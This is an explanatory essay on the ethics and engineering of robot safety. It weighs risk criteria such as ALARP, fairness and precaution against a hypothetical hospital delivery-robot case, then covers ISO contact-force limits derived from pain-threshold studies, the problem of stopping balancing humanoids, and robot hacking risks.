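Comparing robots with human performance has several advantages. People already live with the risks of human work, so the standard is familiar. It stops a company from replacing a careful worker with a cheaper but more dangerous machine. It also doesn't require robots to be perfect. That requirement would be unfair, and it would keep in place human practices that hurt more people.

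The rule as Stahl reports it does not specify whose risk to compare. The hospital robots pass on total injuries, with 2 against 4, but comparing totals ignores the shift of risk from porters to patients. For patients alone the comparison is 2 against 0, and the robots fail. Applying the rule separately to each group, so that nobody may be worse off with the robot than with the human, would protect patients, but it would forbid almost any shift of risk. A robot that injured one patient in a billion trips would fail even if it spared thousands of porters from injury.

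It also matters whether the robot has to outperform a rested porter or one at the end of a night shift. And if porters get hurt because their trolleys have bad brakes, a mediocre robot will look good by comparison, even though it would be more sensible to fix the brakes.

Stahl describes the rule as one part of a wider assessment. For medical technologies, BS 8611 always calls for balancing the ethical hazards against the benefits to users. It also calls for reviewing the hazards with the people and animals they may affect. The comparison between robot and human risk works well as a warning, since a robot that is riskier than a person for everyone around it needs a very strong justification, but it is much less useful as grounds for approving a robot.

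### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to do more than improve on the status quo. They must reduce risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The key case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The mine owner could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

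This favours safety. Suppose a lower speed limit near the wards would prevent half of the injuries the robots cause, or one every two years, but slower deliveries would cost the hospital £50,000 a year. If the hospital values preventing an injury at £40,000, the speed limit is worth £20,000 a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the hospital may reject it only if a cost of two and a half times the benefit is *grossly* disproportionate. HSE has no formula for deciding that, but it holds that the permitted ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk, and that an employer cannot reject a measure because it is unable to pay for it.

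ALARP also affects which options the hospital has to compare. When several options are reasonably practicable, HSE expects the one with the lowest residual risk, and it will not accept a riskier option just because it is much cheaper. So besides its current trolleys and the robots on offer, the hospital has to consider trolleys with better brakes, robots with their own lift, and anything else that would do the job.

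Around this duty HSE built a wider framework, first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations. It sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. "Tolerable" does not mean "acceptable" here. It means that society is willing to live with a risk for the sake of certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and under proper control, although not everyone would agree to it without reservation. HSE gives three guideline figures for a person's risk of death:

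- Above 1 in 1,000 a year, a risk is unacceptable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups.
- Above 1 in 10,000 a year, it is unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society.
- Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable for both.

Between the upper and lower limits, people may run a risk only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. Even when the risk is below one in a million, employers must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. The scheme is attractive because it combines criteria that look weak alone. The upper limit protects each individual, costs and benefits are weighed below that limit, and established good practice sets a minimum standard of precaution at every level of risk.

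Applying the figures to the hospital requires converting injuries into deaths. If one injury in a hundred is fatal, which is a pessimistic assumption, a porter's yearly risk of death is 1 in 5,000, which is tolerable. The average patient's is 1 in 5 million, far inside the broadly acceptable region. But averages can mislead, so HSE's inspectors assess risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. If 200 long-stay patients who walk the corridors every day suffered half of the patients' injuries, each would face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 40,000. That is still tolerable but no longer negligible, and the hospital would have to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further.

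HSE also has rules for safety measures that move a risk from one group to another. If both groups face the same hazard, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street, the added risk to the public counts against the benefit to the workers. If the hazard is a new one, the employer has to reduce it separately, and must drop the measure if the new risk, properly controlled, is still greater than the old one. The robots would be acceptable under either rule, at 2 injuries against 4, provided that the injuries are about equally severe. But these rules cover measures taken for safety, and a hospital may want delivery robots mainly to save money.

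One objection to the scheme is that its limits are very loose. If robots exposed each of the 50,000 patients to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would kill five patients a year, and the hospital would still be at the limit for the public. No hospital would keep such robots for long. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they were set with the hardest activities to control in mind. In 1999/2000 even construction workers had a yearly risk of death of only 1 in 21,438. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry still uses the document widely, and their title shows that they disapprove of the results. The limits also cover only death, and not, for example, the harm to a patient who becomes afraid to leave her room. Limits for robots that touch people need a different basis, such as pain.

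HSE treats the figures as guidelines to use with common sense, and public concern can override them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres even though the historic risk of death was low. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable line, but HSE still took enforcement action, partly because some landlords were putting tenants at risk to save the cost of simple checks. HSE also specifically mentions hazards that fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or other vulnerable people, a group that includes patients. This flexibility means that someone has to judge whether the public's concern is a good reason to override the figures.

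The framework is old, but HSE says that the framework's principles have not changed and that it still relies on them, though it does not offer them as guidance for employers. HSE is reviewing its separate ALARP guidelines for inspectors. The minutes of an HSE board meeting (2026) record that employers must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those posed by AI.

### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

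Sparing a porter a broken finger does not compensate a patient who breaks a hip, because the savings and losses fall on different people and nobody experiences the total. This is the central idea behind criteria of fairness and consent, and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has done much to turn it into a usable method. Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, proposed analysing a risk through three parties. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, develops the method in three steps. First, the analyst identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, though one person can have several of these roles. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles. Finally, the analyst examines more closely whether the risk is worth it for each individual, how risks and benefits are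 distributed, what rights people have, and who has power over whom.

In the hospital, the managers make the decision and gain from lower costs, but they are not exposed to the robots in the way that patients are. This ought to arouse suspicion, because the managers can impose a risk without bearing it themselves. The patients have no part in the decision. They came because they were ill, and many could not go elsewhere. The porters, by contrast, knew about the trolleys when they took the job, and they are paid for their work.

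Fairness does not clearly favour the trolleys. A porter who badly needs the wages has not consented very freely either. For years a hundred people on low pay have each had a 1 in 50 chance of injury to bring others their lunch. It could well be fairer to spread a smaller burden over 50,000 patients, at a 1 in 50,000 chance each. Much depends on whether the patients benefit. If the savings pay for another nurse on the ward, the robots may be worth the risk even to the patients who bear it, but if the savings leave the hospital, the patients bear a new risk for someone else's benefit.

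If every affected person had to consent, a single patient could veto the robots, however much good they did. van de Poel (2015) draws on Hansson for this point in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, and adds that it may be hard to identify everyone a new technology will affect. Similarly, a right against all risk would forbid the robots, but also the porters' trolleys, cars and visitors with colds, so there must be some risks that people may impose on one another. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that few philosophers have tried to work out which risks these are, and that their attempts remain sketches.

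One reply is that consent need not be individual. People put up with risks from their neighbours' driving because they drive too, or at least use the shops that lorries supply. Patients can likewise demand an arrangement that benefits them too, gives them a say and compensates them if they are hurt. Some philosophers would ask whether any affected person could reasonably reject the arrangement. This approach sets no numerical limit on risk, and fair-minded people could still disagree about the hospital. But unlike the earlier criteria, it recognises that the same robots with the same injury rate can be acceptable in one hospital and unacceptable in another, depending on the arrangement.

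### Precaution and paralysis

The injury rates discussed so far were known, but for a new robot they usually aren't. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation. Veruggio's roadmap takes its wording from the Wingspread Statement of January 1998, which calls for precautionary measures against threats to human health or the environment without waiting for full proof. The roadmap derives further rules from the principle, including non-discrimination, data protection, informed consent, equity and non-instrumentalisation (not using people merely as tools). Its version of the principle therefore already covers much of the fairness criterion.

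The best argument for precaution is that if the hospital waits for proof that the robots are dangerous before slowing them down, that proof will come from injuries to patients.

The principle can also be used to block anything, because nearly every new machine "raises threats of harm" to somebody, and so does nearly every decision to do without one. In the hospital, the well-established threat comes from the trolleys, which injure two porters a year. A manager who banned whatever might cause harm would have to ban both the trolleys and the robots, and the medicines would not be delivered. Van de Poel also objects that reasoning from scenarios can draw attention to thrilling but very unlikely ones. His example is "grey goo", tiny self-copying robots that consume all the matter on the planet.

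Guglielmo Tamburrini cautions in the roadmap that, when the principle is applied, "precaution should not produce paralysis of science and technology", but he does not define where precaution ends and paralysis begins. Under the Wingspread wording, precaution means taking measures, which need not be bans. The hospital could run its robots at night, keep them out of the busiest corridors or send a porter with them for the first few months.

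Precaution is most useful against harms that nobody has counted. Patients recovering from surgery need to walk. If the robots make some of them nervous enough to stay in bed, they may recover more slowly, and nobody will record this as an accident. The hospital has no proof that this will happen, but it has enough reason to ask patients about it and to keep one corridor free of robots.

### Treating the first robots as an experiment

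Van de Poel starts from the same ignorance but draws a different conclusion. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to readily assess its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. Prediction won't solve the problem, because of a dilemma of control described by the technology scholar David Collingridge. A technology's social effects are unknown while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are known, it is too entrenched to change easily. Introducing such a technology is therefore an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one, and van de Poel thinks people should run it like a responsible experiment.

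To find out what that requires, he went through three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American "Common Rule") and adapted their demands to technology. He ended up with 16 conditions, based on four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. For the hospital they would mean something like this:

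- Before any patient meets a robot, the hospital uses every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, such as tests in an empty wing.
- It starts with one ward and expands deliberately, monitoring what happens while protecting privacy.
- It is able and willing to stop, and everyone knows whose job it is to do so.
- It keeps its trolleys and its porters, so that it can still go back.
- Patients know about the trial, have some influence over it and can withdraw from it.
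- Vulnerable patients, such as people with dementia, stay out of the trial, get extra protection or gain particularly from it.
- The risks and benefits are fairly distributed, and the hospital reverses any harm or, if it can't, compensates for it.

Withdrawing is harder than refusing a pill, because a patient can't easily avoid the corridors that robots use. The hospital would need robot-free wards to make withdrawal a practical option.

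Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimised body instead of individual consent. A board of managers is probably not such a body. He acknowledges the danger of a tyranny of the majority, in which most people vote for a benefit and a few bear the burden. The conditions on influence, withdrawal, vulnerable people and fair distribution are meant to prevent this. People must be able to reasonably expect some social benefit, but he does not require a favourable ratio of benefits to risks, because nobody knows the ratio yet.

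A large practical weakness of this approach is that small experiments reveal little about rare injuries. Suppose the first ward sees 10,000 robot trips. Even if the robots were ten times as dangerous as promised and injured 20 patients per million trips, the expected number of injuries would be 0.2, and there would be an 82% chance of seeing none. A hospital that expands after a trial without injuries has therefore learned almost nothing about the risk of serious ones. To learn anything useful, it has to count near misses, such as emergency stops and patients who jump out of the way. It also has to decide before the trial how many near misses would end it, because otherwise it can always find a reason to continue.

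Van de Poel's conditions require that somebody can stop the experiment, but they don't say how many injuries or near misses are too many. The hospital has to use one of the other criteria to set that limit. According to Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a summary of a textbook chapter, nobody has formally tested the approach in an institutionalised form. Van de Poel presents the conditions as a first attempt. Each holds unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, and he wants people to debate and revise the list rather than treat it as a checklist. The conditions seem well worth adopting for any robot with a short track record. The main danger is that people will use "it's only a trial" to excuse robots that would fail every other test.

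### Which disagreements more data could settle

Suppose the hospital calls a meeting and some people disagree about facts, such as whether the robots injure fewer people than the trolleys. Settling that question is possible, but it takes more data than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of telling 4 injuries per million trips from 2, at the usual 5% significance level, the trolleys and the robots would each have to make about 12 million trips. At 500,000 trips a year, that takes 24 years. A hundred hospitals of the same size, half of them with robots, could collect enough data in about six months if they all counted injuries the same way.

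The figure of zero for patient injuries also needs checking. If the trolleys have injured no patient in a million trips, their true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, by a standard statistical rule for events that have not yet happened, and that is higher than the robots' rate. The objection that robots would bring patients a completely new risk may therefore be wrong, and a longer accident record could show this.

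Data could also show how severe the injuries are, which patients suffer them and whether frightened patients stop walking. It helps to know how each figure was produced. The Open University warns in its teaching material that a one-in-a-million estimate is often an upper bound and the real risk is probably lower. If the robots' figure is an upper bound and the porters' figure is an average of past accidents, the comparison is biased against the robots.

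Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether a patient's injury should count for more than a porter's, or whether wages make the porters' risk acceptable. They can also disagree about whether a cost of two and a half times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and about who has the right to decide on the patients' behalf. Someone has to make these choices, preferably in public and with patients and porters present.

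The line between the two kinds of disagreement can shift, because engineering can change the facts in dispute. If a separate service lift and a softer bumper brought the patients' injuries close to zero at a reasonable cost, the person who adds up harms and the person who worries about fairness would both accept the robots, without either having to convince the other. The hospital might do better to spend its money on the lift and the bumper than on finding out whether the robots injure two or three patients per million trips.

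## Limits on contact force and the problem of stopping

The hospital would need to know how hard a robot may push against a person before choosing a softer bumper. Factories operated without such a limit for decades because they tried to keep robots and people apart.

### What fences could and could not do

According to *Robot hazards* (2018), a review of robot accidents and security flaws, an industrial robot first killed someone in 1979. Robert Williams, 25, had climbed a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to count parts by hand. A robot arm that fetched parts from the rack approached silently, hit him in the head and killed him instantly. It kept working for half an hour before his colleagues found him. There was no fence or alarm, and the arm could not detect people. A jury later found that the manufacturer had not taken enough care with the design, and his family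 won $10 million.

The Kawasaki plant in Japan where Kenji Urada died in 1981 had a wire mesh fence. Unhooking it would have cut the robot's power, but Urada apparently jumped over it, and the arm pinned him against another machine.

A fence with a power switch is a sound idea because it keeps people out of the cell while the arm is moving. It fails when someone wants to get in without stopping the machine. Nobody seems to know how often that happens. *Robot hazards* cites an American count of at least 33 deaths and injuries in 30 years, which looks far too low given that it also cites more than 100 robot accidents a year in Germany alone.

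Collaborative robots are robot arms meant to work next to people without a fence. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that such robots could make people less tempted to bypass safety guards, because the work area is left open. The open area also means that nobody can rule out contact between a person and the robot.

ISO responded in 2016 with a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The robot can stop when someone comes in, a person can guide it by hand, it can slow down and stop as someone approaches, or it can keep moving with limited power and force. With the last option, a moving robot may hit somebody, so there needs to be a limit on how hard it can hit.

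In 2025 ISO added these limits unchanged to ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The new edition uses "collaborative" to describe only an application, which includes the robot, its tool, task and surroundings, rather than the robot alone. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots had earlier given a good reason for this change in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether a gentle arm is still acceptable when it is handling a knife.

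### Measuring where pain begins

ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits for unintended contact at the onset of pain rather than the point of injury, and treats even slight injuries as unacceptable, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. *Pain threshold map*, from Germany's statutory accident insurance (DGUV), defines the pain threshold as the point at which a growing sense of pressure turns into a first sense of pain. Pain is also easier to study than injury, because researchers can press on a volunteer until it starts to hurt but can't continue until they cause an injury.

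The University of Mainz ran the main experiment for DGUV and finished it in 2014. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that the volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A device pressed a probe against 29 places on the body with steadily rising force until the volunteer felt pain. The median threshold was 58 newtons (N) at the pad of the index finger, roughly the weight of six kilograms, and 15 N at the chewing muscle. The researchers saw 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements.

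Researchers in Mainz tested slow pressure, like that of a robot clamping someone against a surface. Behrens, of the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg, and Pliske, a trauma surgeon, also tested impacts in studies from 2015 to 2019. Their pendulum weighed up to about 16 kg and hit the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they couldn't tell when the blow was coming and tense their muscles.

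These experiments left out many people. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to people who are ill. Behrens and Pliske excluded anyone above working age and anyone with a condition that might put them at risk, and neither group tested children. The Magdeburg doctors also ruled out all tests on the neck muscle because pressure on the nerves there could make a volunteer faint, so Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck's limits from those of the chewing muscle.

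The standard's scope fits this group of volunteers fairly well. ISO 10218-2 does not apply where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). This exclusion is prudent, but it leaves the hypothetical hospital without a contact force limit for its patients.

Pain thresholds vary widely even among healthy working adults, so someone has to choose whose threshold becomes the limit. Behrens and Pliske report that ISO/TS 15066 uses the third quartile, the value below which three quarters of the volunteers' thresholds lie. Contact at that limit would therefore hurt three out of four volunteers, at least slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against going beyond the onset of pain. In the Mainz fingertip data, a limit that spared nine people out of ten would be 35 N, while the third quartile lies between 58 N and 102 N. A later clinical trial, *Assessment of Pain Onset and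 Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, found that pain began below ISO's limits and reached the most that people could bear above them. Very few of those who went that far had even minor bruises. The limits therefore seem to prevent injury better than they prevent pain.

### Turning a force into a speed

ISO/TS 15066 sets a separate contact force limit for each part of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the table, which limits a robot's clamping force to 140 N on the chest, 65 N on the face and 220 N on the thigh. For an impact shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows twice as much force, or 280 N on the chest.

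A controller can't set the force of a collision in advance, but it can set the robot's speed. To get from one to the other, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two weights with a spring between them. The robot is one weight, the part of the body that it hits is the other, and the flesh is the spring. The highest permitted speed is then

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(human) + 1/m(robot)

The symbols mean:

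- v: the robot's speed relative to the person just before contact, in metres per second
- F: the largest permitted force on that part of the body, in newtons
- k: the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre
- m(human): the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision, in kilograms
- m(robot): the effective mass of the robot, in kilograms
- μ: the "reduced mass", which combines the two masses

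Zanella and colleagues derive the formula by considering a robot that hits a person who is standing still. The flesh compresses until the robot and the body are moving at the same speed, which is when the force is greatest. Momentum is conserved, so the shared speed is v × m(robot) / (m(robot) + m(human)). At that speed, the robot and the person together have ½μv² less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact, and that energy has gone into the flesh. A spring under a force F stores energy F²/2k, so setting this equal to ½μv² and solving for v gives the formula.

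For the chest, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table gives a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/10, so μ is 8 kg. The permitted speed is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s, roughly half normal walking speed. A collision at that speed compresses the chest by about 11 mm and stores about 1.6 joules in it.

The effective masses are partly conventions. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 uses 2 kg because some of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For a thigh it uses 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away. For the robot it uses the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious, though in some postures a robot arm hits harder than the estimate would imply.

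The formula also assumes that the person can move back. For someone standing against a wall, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the human mass as infinite, so that μ equals the robot's mass. With the 140 N clamping limit, the permitted speed for the chest drops to 0.28 m/s. The difference is much larger for a hand, which weighs little and gives way easily. By the same calculation, the 10 kg robot may hit a free hand at about 1.4 m/s but a hand resting on a table at only 0.16 m/s, so the engineer who sets the speed has to know where people will put their hands.

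### Which of these numbers are moral choices

Changing one number at a time in the chest example shows how much each of them matters:

| Change | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 m/s |
| A lighter arm, with an effective mass of 5 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| Padding on the robot that is as stiff as the chest | 0.89 m/s |
| A force limit of 110 N instead of 280 N | 0.25 m/s |

The lighter arm and the padding are engineering measures that let the robot work faster without increasing the force on the person. Engineers can check this with a force sensor.

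The 110 N in the last row is the limit that Behrens and Pliske propose for an impact on the breastbone, based on tests with 20 people. They regard most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional. Their proposed limits are much lower than ISO's for the trunk but higher for the fingertips, at more than 400 N compared with 280 N. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in measurement, which better experiments could reduce. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, found that results vary considerably because each study sets up the contact differently.

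The effect of contact area also has to be determined by experiment. Zanella and colleagues reason that a robot with twice the contact area can be allowed to move twice as fast, because the pressure stays the same. Behrens and Pliske assume that this holds only for small areas and that the permitted force stops rising beyond a certain size. An engineer who applied the first rule to a large, flat bumper could let the robot move far too fast.

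Experiments cannot determine whether the limit should be pain or injury, or whether it should protect a quarter of the volunteers from pain or nine tenths of them. DGUV let the standards committee decide what to do with the Mainz data. DGUV also describes such low-level contacts "not as injuries, but as unpleasant strain events". This description implies that an employer may expose workers to them, although it sounds like a technical classification.

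It matters whose body sets the limit, too. In Mainz, men and metal workers could take more pressure before it hurt, so a limit based on that group may be too high for a woman who works in an office. (The Magdeburg studies found no significant difference between industrial workers and other people.)

Consent is the hardest of these questions. Every volunteer in Magdeburg signed a form and could refuse without giving a reason or end a test at any moment. In the clamping tests, volunteers held a switch that made the rod spring back. A worker beside a robot has no such switch and, like the hospital's porters, may have had little choice about taking the job. The worker may therefore be subject to the same force limit as the volunteers while having much less say in it.

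### Design first, warnings last

The safeguards for robot arms come in the same order as those for the parcel conveyor. The first is safer design, which means light parts, rounded edges, soft covers and a tool without a blade. Next come protective devices, such as laser scanners that slow the arm when someone comes close and sensors that stop it on contact, followed by signs and training.

The steps come in this order because each later one depends on more things going right at the moment of danger. A rounded edge stays round when the software crashes, but a scanner has to be working and pointing the right way. Urada's fence belonged to the middle step, and it depended on people using the opening.

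ISO 21260, a draft standard on contact between people and machinery in general, keeps this order. It also sorts contacts by how often they happen, which the speed formula leaves out. A bump that barely hurts matters more if it happens forty times a shift than if it happens once a year.

### A humanoid hits the sensor

In May 2026 Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a production engineering institute in Stuttgart, published the results of its first full test of a humanoid robot, a Chinese-made Unitree G1 that is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg. The institute had received the robot a year earlier, with firmware version 1.04. In collisions it produced forces of more than 500 N, which Fraunhofer IPA calls far above the pain thresholds that the standard permits.

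Fraunhofer IPA's safety guide, *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), reports collision tests in which engineers ran each collision at least three times and averaged the peak forces. A hand swinging downwards at normal speed hit the sensor with about 190 N. Halving the movement time raised the force to about 500 N, more than the doubling predicted by the simple formula. Walking at about 1 m/s, the robot struck with about 530 N at its belly and 510 N at its chest. The guide compares these figures with ISO's impact limits of 220 N for a person's belly, 280 N for a hand and 440 N for a thigh or knee.

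The test makes a good case that the G1 can hurt someone's hand, but it is less clear whether it would hurt an adult's belly. The sensor's spring had a stiffness of 75 N/mm, which matches a hand in ISO's table. A belly's stiffness is only 10 N/mm, which lowers the peak force. The formula scales 530 N on the sensor to about 190 N on a belly, which is under the limit. But a direct calculation using ISO's rule for arms, which counts half the robot's mass, gives about 350 N, well over the limit.

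Fraunhofer IPA expects lighter collisions with the G1 to cause injuries that heal, but thinks that larger and heavier humanoids could do permanent damage. It also points out in its guide that humanoids do not yet have the certified safety functions of collaborative arms. A programmer can set a G1 to move slowly, but no certified safety function enforces that limit.

Besides measuring collisions, the researchers found that the G1 kept its balance well and might be clean enough for some clean rooms. They also found a Bluetooth flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker take complete control of the robot. Fraunhofer IPA sells these tests to manufacturers and users, so it has some interest in people wanting independent checks, but it reports good results as well as bad ones. None of the forces it published were measured during a fall.

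### When switching off makes things worse

If a robot arm bolted to the floor goes wrong, the usual response is to cut its power. The motors can then no longer drive the arm into anybody, and its base keeps it upright. But an arm that stops while pinning someone may keep them pinned, and a gripper that loses power can drop its load. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls for a separate "normal stop", for example at the end of a shift, which must not release the load by accident. According to IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, the normal stop should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

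Zanella and colleagues remark that leaving the robot switched off would trivially meet the safety standards. That is true of an arm on a pedestal, but a two-legged robot must constantly correct its balance, and cutting its power while it is standing can make it fall on someone next to it.

A fall could be much worse than a bump. By a rough calculation, if the G1 toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6 m/s, ten times the permitted speed in the chest example. The fall would release about 230 joules, compared with the 1.6 joules the chest had to absorb. A real robot would probably fold at the knees, and a person would take only part of the energy, but someone kneeling beside it could still be badly hurt.

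An engineer can cut the power to a bolted arm and be fairly sure of the result, but a standing humanoid needs some of its systems to keep working while it stops. Its emergency stop could, for example, halt the arms while the legs keep balancing, or lower the robot into a crouch before the power goes off. Both methods rely on the same computer, motors and battery whose failure may be the reason for stopping.

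An empty battery can have the same effect as pressing the stop button, and Fraunhofer IPA lists it among the causes of falls. In the institute's test, the G1 ran for 1 hour and 49 minutes on one charge in a typical mix of standing and walking, so its battery would run low several times a day.

Fraunhofer IPA advises that everyone near a humanoid should be able to reach a stop control, and that manufacturers should follow the work on what counts as a "safe state" for such robots. The safe state has to be settled first, because without one the stop control could itself cause an accident. Similarly, the 2006 demand that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy can't extend to a legged robot's control of its balance.

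Until someone solves this, the most dependable safeguard is to keep people outside the area the robot could fall into. For a G1, that area extends at least 1.3 m in every direction, and farther if the robot stumbles first. Keeping people out may well require a fence, and the robot then loses much of the advantage of being able to work among people.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is working on a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1. BSI explains that existing standards leave a gap. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks created when they move around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the service robot standard, ISO 13482, does not cover industrial workplaces.

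The work officially began in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told a conference that they aim to publish around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. The experts found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, because the number of arms and legs varies and some have wheels. They instead defined a category based on physics, which covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", including four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

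By mid-2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, so its requirements can still change. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover installing it. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. That exclusion could matter because people steer some humanoids remotely, and these fall just as hard as other humanoids when their power fails.

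In the meantime, manufacturers can borrow from other standards, but Fraunhofer IPA says they must be able to show which requirements they have adopted. Franklin advises them to plan for safety and certification from the start of development. That seems wise, because redesigning a robot around a new kind of stop is hard once it is in use in many factories.

The draft also applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. For humanoids in homes, it refers to standards such as ISO 13482, which requires a design that guarantees the robot's stability under all circumstances. Fraunhofer IPA lists this requirement among those that are difficult or impossible to apply to humanoids.

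## Protection against hacking and misuse

On a humanoid such as the Unitree G1, the speed limit that protects people nearby is a software setting, so anyone who breaks into the software can change it. Veruggio's contributors asked for hardware and software keys in 2006, and RoboTed's assessors rated weak security as a high risk.

### People who never agreed to the risk

According to *Robot hazards*, hacking a computer can cause its owner large losses, but the damage is mostly virtual, whereas a hacked robot can also injure people. In 2009, a University of Washington team tested three home and toy robots and identified scenarios in which such a robot might harm its owner or the home.

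The moral case for security is that the person who gets hurt often had no say in how secure the robot should be. A maker saves money by leaving out a login and an owner saves time by ignoring an update, but a visitor knocked over by the robot gains nothing from either decision. Hansson's method of asking who decides, who gains and who is exposed would reveal this problem. The visitor also can't protect herself, because a hijacked robot looks like any other, whereas a worn-out one might make a grinding noise that warns her.

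Spying raises the same problem. Matellán, Rodríguez-Lera and Balsa point out that a smartphone can also leak data, but it can't go into a bedroom by itself and take a picture. In Robohub's *The scourge of the RoboTroll is already upon us* (2013), a member of the group behind the EPSRC principles recalls worrying about companion robots because they would probably both store data and be networked. Many of the people a robot can see are not its users. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* mentions children who are in the room while others work with a robot, and care-home residents whom someone can watch remotely through a robot. They haven't agreed to be seen by an intruder, and it is doubtful whether they have agreed to be seen by the staff.

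A hacked robot can also do harm without touching or filming anyone. According to Electronics360's *Cybersecurity for consumer robots*, an intruder could use it to scare away pets, discourage visitors or leave threatening messages, or could threaten to destroy a robot its owner has grown fond of. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) warns that such attacks will probably target vulnerable people, such as lonely older owners. These are predictions, but it is easy to imagine the child who loves her bear or the patient who trusts his care robot as a victim.

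*Application of Social Robots in Healthcare* concludes that designers must take more care over security when users are frail. It adds that no social robot can be completely secure, because nobody can fully predict how people will trick it or its users. Someone therefore has to decide how much insecurity is acceptable, and the usual way of calculating risk is a poor guide to that decision.

### Faults and attackers

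Attackers look for whichever part of a robot is still unprotected, so protecting one part can make attacks on another more likely. By contrast, an engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails by testing a few hundred of them, and protecting another part of the robot does not raise that rate.

Hacking undermines a standard safety calculation. Suppose a delivery robot has two scanners, and each misses a person once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both scanners miss the same person once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), so the second scanner makes the robot a thousand times less likely to miss someone. But if one computer controls both scanners, an intruder on that computer can switch them both off, and the second scanner adds no protection.

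An attacker can also use the same flaw against many robots. If each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault in any year, on average one robot goes wrong each year, and a mechanic deals with it. If the robots instead share a software flaw, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody uses it against all of them, the expected number of dangerous robots is still one a year. Expected harm therefore does not distinguish the two cases, although in the second nothing happens for a long time and then all 1,000 robots go wrong on the same day.

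Access to one robot can give an attacker control of others. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security firm IOActive, describes how access to one robot lawnmower exposed 267 others, any of which the testers could have commanded. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), from Modern Robotics & A.I., reports that a researcher who had bought two Shark robot vacuums could control the second with credentials from the first. In one day he saw about 674,000 vacuums on the network that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature. He did not take control of those, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

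The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate than the probability of a fault. After a million uneventful trips, engineers can put an upper limit on a robot's fault rate, because future trips will be much like past ones. But those trips are weak evidence about attacks if someone then finds a security flaw. The chance of an attack depends on who has a motive, how much skill it takes and whether anyone has published instructions, and all of these can change within a week.

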